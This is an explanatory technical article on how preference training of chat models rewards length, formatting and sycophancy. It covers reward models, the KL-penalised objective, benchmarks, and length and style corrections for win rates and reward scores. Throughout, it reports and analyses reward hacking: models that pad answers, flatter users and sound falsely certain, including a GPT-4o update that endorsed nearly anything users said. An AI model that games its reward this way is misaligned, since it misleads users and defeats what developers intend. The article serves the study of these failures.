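# Limiting length and tone exploits in chat model training with reward models and written principles

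## How preference training comes to reward length and tone

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this further training is preference training, in which people or other language models compare answers to the same prompt, and the model is trained to make the answers they judged better more probable. Preference training has made chat models far more useful, but it has also taught many of them to write more than a question needs, often while praising the person who asked and sounding more certain than the facts support.

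These habits persist because they raise the reward, the score that training maximises. A length exploit raises the reward by adding words that do not improve the answer. A tone exploit raises it through changes in manner (flattery, false confidence, showy formatting) that do not improve the answer either. Sycophancy, the most studied tone exploit, means agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts support.

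Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. A plain answer needs 17 words:

> Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water. Then cool it in cold water to stop the cooking.

A padded, flattering answer gives the same instructions in 71:

> What a great question, and it shows how much care you take in the kitchen! Boiling an egg well is one of those simple skills that really pay off. You should cook it for ten to twelve minutes in boiling water, and once those ten to twelve minutes are over, cool it in cold water to stop the cooking. Follow these steps and you are guaranteed a perfect egg every time.

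The extra 54 words contain no cooking advice, and nobody could honestly give the guarantee at the end. For their experiments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built many similar pairs, but changed one feature at a time and held the rest as steady as they could. Such counterfactual pairs show which feature changes a score. The egg answers differ in length, flattery and assurance at once, as answers from real models usually do.

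### How comparisons become a score

Training requires a score for any answer the model might write, but the comparisons cover only some of those answers. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a reward model, which is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text.

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability that an annotator chooses answer A over answer B as

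P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Only the difference between them matters, because the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) with d = r(A) − r(B). If the padded egg answer scores 1.4 and the plain one 1.0, then d is 0.4 and the formula predicts that annotators pick the padded answer about 60% of the time. Scores of 11.4 and 11.0 would predict the same.

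Training infers the reward model's scores from annotators' choices. The loss for each comparison is −log P(chosen over rejected), and training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss. Suppose annotators picked the padded answer in 60 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is then log(60/40), or about 0.405. The data does not include the reasons for those 60 choices. Some annotators may have found the padded answer friendlier, and others may have skimmed both answers and taken length for thoroughness, but the padded answer scores 0.405 higher either way.

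### How the score shapes the policy

The chat model in training is, mathematically, a policy: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Developers adjust it to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model. To compute the divergence, take the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's, then average the logarithm of that ratio over answers the policy writes. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

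This problem has an exact solution. At the optimum,

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Now take a policy that can write only the two egg answers, and let them earn the same reward except for the padded answer's bonus of 0.405. The odds of the padded answer grow by a factor of exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

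| β | Share of padded answers, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

When β is 1 and the starting model writes padded and unpadded answers equally often, the trained policy reproduces the annotators' 60 to 40 split. When β is 0.1, it writes the padded answer almost every time, although annotators chose the unpadded one 40% of the time. The bonus for padding is the same in every row, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens as β falls.

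Real training runs do use small values. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a coefficient of 0.04 in its standard runs. The table does not carry over directly to such runs, because reward models use different score scales and training usually stops short of the optimum. The table also assumes that the answers are otherwise equal. If the padded answer contained a mistake that lowered its score by 0.6 points, the net gap would be −0.195, and a lower β would push that answer's probability toward zero instead. A small bonus for length or tone therefore does the most harm when the reward model scores the answers' content about equally.

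### The methods in use

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it doesn't change the policy. The system draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. If one egg answer in ten is padded and padded answers always score slightly higher, the chance of selecting a padded answer is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for N = 4 and 81% for N = 16. Only the ranking affects the selection, so among otherwise equal answers a bonus of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.405.

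Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy using sampled answers, each scored by its reward minus the KL penalty. It raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, taking small steps to keep training stable.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the separate network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In its original form, it also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When those rewards differ only by a small length bonus, this division makes the bonus affect training as much as a large reward difference would.

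Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. They solve the optimum formula for the reward, which equals β × log(policy probability / starting probability) plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers. With the same comparisons and ideal fitting, DPO produces the same policy as training with a reward model, so the 60-to-40 split over the egg answers has the same effect.

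All of these methods need a source of judgments, which need not be a person. Developers can give an AI judge (a language model that compares or grades answers) the prompt, both answers and a written principle, such as "choose the answer that helps the user most without unnecessary words". The judge's choice then enters the dataset exactly as an annotator's would. Constitutional training does this at scale, with principles drawn from one written document. A written principle makes the standard explicit and easy to change, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots.

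### Where the pull towards length and tone begins

The 60% in the egg example is close to the rate in real datasets. Singhal and colleagues counted how often the longer of two answers won in three datasets. It won 55.7% of the time where people compared answers to open questions, 59.6% where upvotes on the Stack Exchange websites decided the winner, and 63.1% in a synthetic set where researchers had prompted a model to write one good and one bad answer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes a consistent but modest tendency for people to choose the longer answer.

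Agreement with the user has a comparable effect. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

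*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger analysis, points to a narrower problem. It grades how agreeable the chosen and rejected answers were in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the correct response. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even the harmless cases carry a risk, because a model trained on many examples where the user is right can learn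 that agreement in general earns reward.

The evidence on formatting and assurance is more mixed. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimated which features predict human choices between answers of equal length. Answers with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 points higher in the Chatbot Arena data. In HH-RLHF, the win rate was 14 points lower for answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and on Reddit it was 8 points higher for definitive, unqualified answers. But in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, it was 8 points lower for answers that asserted a definite opinion. Annotators seem to favor assurance when they want advice and penalize it when the subject is contested.

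The evidence on whether AI judges favour longer answers is also mixed. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve AI judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators in seven languages. Ten of the judges picked the longer answer more often than the people did. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, but cautions that the result rests on one rubric and one way of measuring. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.

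Part of the disagreement probably comes from test design. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, note that an established benchmark pads only the worse of two answers. A judge that marks down padding shows no bias on such a test, so they added a version that pads the better answer. An AI judge's treatment of length has to be measured for each judge and task.

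### How the reward model and the optimiser enlarge it

The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested went beyond the annotators' mild leanings. On their counterfactual pairs, human choices correlated slightly negatively with length, list formatting, jargon, agreement and vagueness (−0.12 on average), while the choices of a strong reward model correlated clearly positively with them (+0.36). Flattery was a partial exception. Reward models picked flattering answers about as often as people did, but AI judges picked them roughly 75 to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

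Singhal and colleagues offer an explanation for why reward models favor longer answers. They tracked the gap between the scores a reward model gave the two answers in each training pair during training. Most gaps stayed near zero, which means the model learned little from most pairs. In most of the pairs it separated confidently, the longer answer was the preferred one, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length is easier to detect than content, so a weak correlation with length in the labels can become a strong one in the scores.

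Training then optimises the model for those scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of the egg calculation. For any feature of an answer, the change in its frequency from the starting model to the optimum equals the covariance, under the starting model, between the feature and exp(reward/β), divided by Z. (They write the objective with the inverse of this β.) A feature becomes more common if it is over-represented among the answers with high rewards, and its frequency hardly changes if the starting model almost always or almost never shows it. As β falls, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even where corrections score better on average.

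They also tested the prediction on questions in which the user states a false belief. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so stronger selection increased sycophancy only where the reward models favoured it. Selection for reward can increase length in the same way. In two of the three settings that Singhal and colleagues studied, most of the gain in reward came from longer answers.

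### Reward hacking

The general name for this failure is reward hacking. Wang and colleagues distinguish the true objective, which is what the developers want, from the proxy reward that training can compute. They define reward hacking as optimisation that moves probability towards answers that raise the proxy but lower the true objective. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The term "length exploit" is slightly broader because it also covers added words that neither improve nor worsen the answer.

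In *Lecture 9* of a course on preference training, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted reward model is accurate on its training examples and inaccurate on new ones. In over-optimisation, the policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what users want. Lambert illustrates this with an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a small model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With larger reward models, the gold score peaked later and fell less sharply.

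OpenAI encountered the problem in production in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model endorse nearly anything a user said. The company released the update on 25 April and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's review, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which outweighed the main reward signals during training. The update scored well on the usual benchmarks, and users in trial comparisons preferred it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy.

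## Telling an exploit from a legitimate preference, and measuring it

A test for padding or flattery, like the one OpenAI's release process lacked in April 2025, needs a rule for deciding when a reward is undeserved. Readers often want a long or warm answer, so a reward model may be right to score one higher. Researchers use at least three definitions of length or tone bias, often without saying which one they mean, and these definitions classify ordinary cases differently.

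### Three definitions

Under the correlation definition, a reward model is biased towards a feature if answers with more of it tend to get higher scores. This is the easiest bias to measure, since any set of scored answers is enough. Under the counterfactual definition, the score has to change when only the feature changes, so researchers must build pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. Under the reversal definition, the feature has to make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

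Three invented reward models show how these differ. Each adds 0.5 for every correct instruction in an answer about boiling an egg, and only the bonus per word varies. The plain answer has 17 words and the padded one has 71, and each contains two correct instructions. In the last column, the padded answer gives the wrong cooking time.

| Bonus per word | Plain | Padded | Padded, wrong time |
|---|---|---|---|
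| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 1.17 | 1.71 | 1.21 |

With no bonus per word, padding doesn't raise an answer's score. But if longer answers in the data usually contain more correct instructions, scores will still correlate with length, which counts as a bias only under the correlation definition. A bonus of 0.005 per word meets the counterfactual definition, but the wrong answer still scores lower than the plain one, while at 0.01 it scores higher.

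The correlation can also miss a real bias. If the long answers in a dataset came mostly from a weaker model that made more mistakes, the length bonus and the penalty for mistakes could cancel out, leaving no correlation.

### Hard cases

A fuller answer to the egg question might add that eggs need longer at high altitude because water boils at a lower temperature there. Extra reward for this answer increases the correlation between reward and length, even though the added words are useful to the reader. The counterfactual definition can't classify this extra reward as an exploit or a legitimate preference, because nobody can cut the answer to 17 words without dropping the altitude advice.

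Hedging causes a different difficulty. If someone describes a new mole and asks whether it is cancer, the correct reply is that a description cannot settle the matter and a doctor should look at it. Removing the hedge makes a true answer false, so the two versions do not form a counterfactual pair. The reversal definition works well here. If a confident "no" outscores the hedged reply, the reward model is rewarding confidence over accuracy. Other hedges add nothing, such as a warning in an egg recipe that individual results may vary. Removing these loses no content, so a counterfactual pair will show their effect on the score.

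Suppose a user whose father died last week asks how to cancel the father's phone contract. Two answers give identical instructions, but one opens with a sentence of condolence. Under the counterfactual definition, any extra reward for the condolence is a tone bias, yet most people would call the kinder answer better. Lists raise the same problem, because numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf but break up an argument whose points depend on one another. The reversal definition doesn't help in either case, because neither version is wrong.

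The counterfactual definition therefore needs a reference point, which is the feature's value to the reader on that prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version, in which a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are fixed. Condolence is not spurious by this standard, because it matters to the bereaved. However, the definition gives each feature a single label for a whole collection of prompts and answers, so length counts as relevant even if it affects quality on only some of them. Lamparth and colleagues also acknowledge that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause quality.

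### Words or information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split an answer's appeal into two parts to examine how much of the reward for length is a reward for information. Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the answer. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy (roughly, how hard the text is to predict from the prompt). They assume that perceived quality grows with the sum of the two.

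The researchers tested the split on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. GPT-4 served as judge, baseline and main model under test. When they repeated each answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, the win rate fell below the 50% that the original answers score against themselves. Answers that GPT-4 had deliberately made illogical, biased or full of unrelated detail also lost, despite having similar information mass. The researchers then varied the amount of information by asking for concise or detailed answers. Concise answers had a win rate of 16.0%, and detailed ones 65.8%.

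So GPT-4 was not judging by word count, but the experiment is less decisive about ordinary padding, which is harder to spot than a text pasted three times. Entropy also measures how unpredictable a text is, not how useful it is. The split classes irrelevant detail as low desirability. That makes it nearly true by definition, because whenever a longer answer loses, its desirability must have been low.

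If longer answers win mainly because they contain more, a correction that removes the whole effect of length also removes credit for content. Hu and colleagues instead propose matching lengths before comparing answers. Their AdapAlpaca benchmark has five sets of baseline answers, grouped by length from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same range.

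Comparing answers of matched length helps show how much of DPO's benefit comes from longer answers. DPO lengthened the answers of the largest Tülu 2 model, an open chat model, from 184 to 267 words on average and raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. On a benchmark with matched lengths, the gain was 7.0 points. For the smallest model, the gain was 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 with matched lengths. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different baseline answers, but most of the improvement seems not to have come from length.

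### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues use human choices as the reference point. They studied five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They drew 100 questions from Chatbot Arena for length, structure and jargon. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is a clear fault.

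To build each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The pair consisted of these two rewrites and excluded the original answer, because any rewriting leaves traces of its own, and comparing a rewrite with the original would mix those traces with the effect of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority judgment was final. Paid annotators judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because it required expertise.

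Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the answer with the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which its pick differs from the human majority's. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the features. The four reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for both jargon and vagueness.

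On these questions, people seem to have had a real preference for structure that helps reading, such as lists. The reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was 12.6%, the lowest of the five features. Without the human baseline, structure would have looked like the worst bias of the five.

Sycophancy shows the opposite. Reward models and people picked flattering answers at similar rates, but they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. Two judges who each picked at random would disagree on 50%. The reward models often favored agreement on the wrong questions, which a comparison of overall rates would miss. Some of the disagreement is also human noise, since the annotators did not always agree with each other.

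The pairs don't isolate a single feature as cleanly as the definition requires. In the published example for length, the short answer states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long answer also mentions jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol. A judge may therefore prefer it for the new information or dislike it for the jargon, rather than reacting to its length.

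Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers had a given feature, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time for list-like structure and 54.4% of the time for jargon. To counter such patterns, they added new training pairs made from existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the chosen answer as the winner. Between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature were enough to change the reward models considerably.

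| Feature | Change in skew, points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

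Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but nearly all of the fall came from vagueness and jargon. The reward models picked long answers less often, but their agreement with people about which long answers to pick did not clearly improve. Estimated miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not originally favoured those features more than people did.

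The design of the new pairs makes that likely. The feature always appears in the losing answer, so the data trains the model to penalize lists or agreement in general and includes no examples of when they help. The losing answer was also already worse, so the answers in each pair differ in quality as well as in the feature.

Training on length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well as training on each alone. The share of longer answers chosen fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and the average score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, dropped by only about 0.9%. The experiments didn't include training a chat model on the corrected scores, so they don't show how one would behave.

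### Formatting, and how little data it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers that contained bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links or an affirmative tone, removed that one element, and asked judges to choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs per element and counted any win rate far from 50% as a bias. This test is stricter than a comparison with people, and it would count a preference for a helpful list as a bias. However, deleting bold type changes the wording much less than asking a language model to rewrite the whole answer.

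For each of the six elements, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version containing it in at least 75% of pairs. Reward models varied much more. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of quality separately, was almost neutral on lists (50.5%) and disfavored links (27%), but it chose bold text in 98% of pairs. OffsetBias is an existing reward model retrained on data meant to remove several other biases. After retraining, its preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

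In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, people tended to favour longer answers, bold type and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did in comparable data. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every answer containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. This model scored answers with lists higher in 51% of test pairs and answers with bold text higher in 57.5%. Next they added a few pairs that were identical except that the preferred answer had the formatting. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5% and the preference for bold to 88%. At just 0.14%, the preference for lists was already 71.5%. The full dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs or fewer.

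The experiment probably exaggerates how fragile ordinary datasets are. The researchers had removed all the formatted answers before adding their pairs, so nothing in the remaining data contradicted those pairs, and formatting was the only thing to learn from them. A normal dataset contains some badly written lists that lost their comparisons. Still, it is easy to collect a few hundred consistent examples by accident, for instance from a group of annotators who share a house style.

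Removing the formatted answers from the data is not a good remedy either. In a later experiment, this meant deleting 57% of the pairs. The resulting reward model was almost neutral on bold and lists, but its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.2% on ordinary chat comparisons and from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult ones.

The preference also passed from the reward models to the policies. A Llama 3 chat model that already made heavy use of bold and lists used them even more after DPO, even when the reward model's training data contained no formatted answers. Methods that sample new answers during training made the effect larger. In repeated rounds of DPO, the first round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did on 60,000, and later rounds added more.

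### When style favours the wrong answer

RM-Bench, a benchmark by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), applies the reversal definition directly. For each prompt it has a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, both in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists). Pairing every version of one with every version of the other gives nine comparisons. In three of them the wrong answer has the more elaborate style:

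- right and short against wrong and detailed
- right and short against wrong with Markdown
- right and detailed against wrong with Markdown

On these hard comparisons, the leading reward models of 2024 were right only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The same two answers are also compared in matching styles, so a reward model that fails only on the hard comparisons is probably being misled by style. One that fails on all the comparisons cannot find the mistake.

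The design depends on questions with right and wrong answers, so it covers mathematics, code and facts much better than messages of condolence. It also assumes that a correct short version is as good as the longer one, which some readers would dispute.

General accuracy benchmarks are much less informative about style. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs where only one answer used bold text made up less than 2% of each of the four categories in the first RewardBench. A reward model could therefore strongly prefer bold text and its score would barely drop. The unchanged RewardBench score that Bharadwaj and colleagues report is good evidence that their correction did no broad damage, but it tells us little about the biases themselves. RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), is harder. Most of its prompts have one correct answer among four, and reward models score about 20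 points lower on average than on the first version. Unlike RM-Bench, it does not repeat each answer in several styles.

No fixed set of pairs can certify that a correction works, as Lamparth and colleagues prove, because the policy trained afterwards writes different answers.

### Correcting win rates for length

The benchmarks so far test reward models. A finished chat model needs another kind of measure, because a win rate from an AI judge combines the quality of its answers with the judge's taste for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

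P(model wins) = logistic(quality gap + φ × tanh(length gap / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

where logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The instruction term allows for the fact that the baseline is better at some tasks than others. The tanh function flattens out at large values, so a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. After fitting, they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate.

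Suppose a model's quality gap is −0.2, φ is 0.8, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.61. If we ignore the instruction term, the total is 0.41, which gives a raw win rate of 60%. Removing the length term leaves −0.2 and a win rate of 45%, so the model would lose to the baseline at equal length. If its answers were two standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would rise only to 64%, and the corrected rate would still be 45%.

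The correction rearranged the real leaderboard in a similar way. In March 2024, a fine-tuned version of the small Mistral model, with best-of-16 selection, had a raw win rate of 34.9% and wrote 2,616 characters per answer. An older GPT-4 model had a raw win rate of 15.8% and wrote 1,140 characters per answer. After correction, their win rates were nearly equal, at 30.0% and 30.2% respectively.

Dubois and colleagues also tried to manipulate the score by asking models to be concise or verbose. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its corrected win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. But the older GPT-4's corrected win rate still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%, so the method does not remove the effect of length for every model.

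A deliberate attack cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and left alone only the strong ones that were close to the baseline in length. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, so a naive correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

A related weakness affects honest models. The regression needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate the effect of length, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check that it has both. If a model always writes long answers, the regression cannot separate the model's quality from the effect of length, and the corrected figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

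A deeper disagreement is whether the length-corrected win rate is the right measure. Hu and colleagues had people judge GPT-4's concise answers against its normal ones. The concise answers won 10.8% of the time with people, 16.0% with the AI judge, and 35.2% with the AI judge after length correction. For detailed answers, the three figures were 61.6%, 65.8% and 54.1%. The raw win rate was closer to human judgment in both cases, so Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But Dubois and colleagues found that, across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

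Both results can be true because they concern different comparisons. AI judges tend to favour length more than people do, so correcting for length can bring the ranking of many models closer to human votes. But when one model leaves out information to be brief, the same correction scores it as if it had included that information. The length-controlled win rate is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding how long one model's answers should be.

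Even between models, small differences in corrected win rate should be interpreted with caution. Asking the older GPT-4 for concise or verbose answers moved its corrected win rate by 12 points, while the models in seventh and fifteenth place on the March 2024 leaderboard were 5.1 points apart. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) says it is not yet clear whether models can still game the corrected score. It also argues that many requests have no single correct length, such as a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. Researchers still use the measure. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates.

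### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has human judges, but their votes can reward style too. The site ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression, which estimates a strength for each model rather than a score for each answer. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added length and the numbers of Markdown headings, bold elements and lists to that regression as features. The coefficients on these features capture the average effect of style, and the model strengths reflect what is left.

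They divide each difference by the sum of the two values. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the length feature is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The same 20 extra tokens therefore count far more when both answers are short, where a reader would notice them.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Li and colleagues caution that the analysis is observational. A worked explanation can make an answer both longer and more often correct, as with the fuller answer in the hard cases discussed earlier. A regression on votes cannot identify such answers, so it would attribute part of the gain in correctness to style.

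The method has since spread to other features and sites. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues introduced a control for emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that in September 2025 controlled for length, Markdown and loading time.

The *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) shows that the operators treat these corrections as provisional. In August 2025 they set the search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This implies that style control was the default elsewhere. In May 2026 they found two new biases in battles that start in the middle of a conversation: voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had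 written the earlier turns had an advantage. They added a regression term for each. In June 2026 they launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It uses records of what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt, rather than votes alone.

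## Penalties and corrections applied to the reward score

A developer who finds that a reward model overvalues length can adjust its scores before using them for training or best-of-N selection, instead of retraining the reward model. This takes little effort, and it works on reward models that someone else trained. The hard part is deciding how much to subtract, because a long answer may deserve a high score.

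### How much of the reward was length

Singhal and colleagues provided early evidence that the reward score needed correcting. They trained a small Llama model with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (open questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (synthetic comparisons). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To find out how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers, one study sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards inside each bin. Gains within bins, where length hardly varies, made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less room to lengthen them.

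They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

This reward is highest when an answer has the target length L. AI judges compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. As a further check, the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

| Setting | Win rate with a reward model | With the length formula | Longest of eight |
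|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The judges may have preferred longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the policy trained on the formula had a higher win rate than the longest of eight sampled answers, even though its own answers were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with plausible detail. When they removed the penalty, answers in those two settings got longer and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Some of the added length was therefore probably useful.

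They tried four countermeasures during PPO, with limited success: tripling the KL coefficient to 0.12, dropping very long answers from the training batches, standardising the rewards, and adding a reward term that fell as answers approached a maximum length. With the length term, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the term cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but they won only 44% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. None of the four changes beat ordinary PPO in any setting, and the answers always stayed longer than the starting model's.

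Length balancing changes the reward model's training data by discarding comparisons until, for each difference in length, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original reward model had apparently learned mostly to prefer longer answers. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

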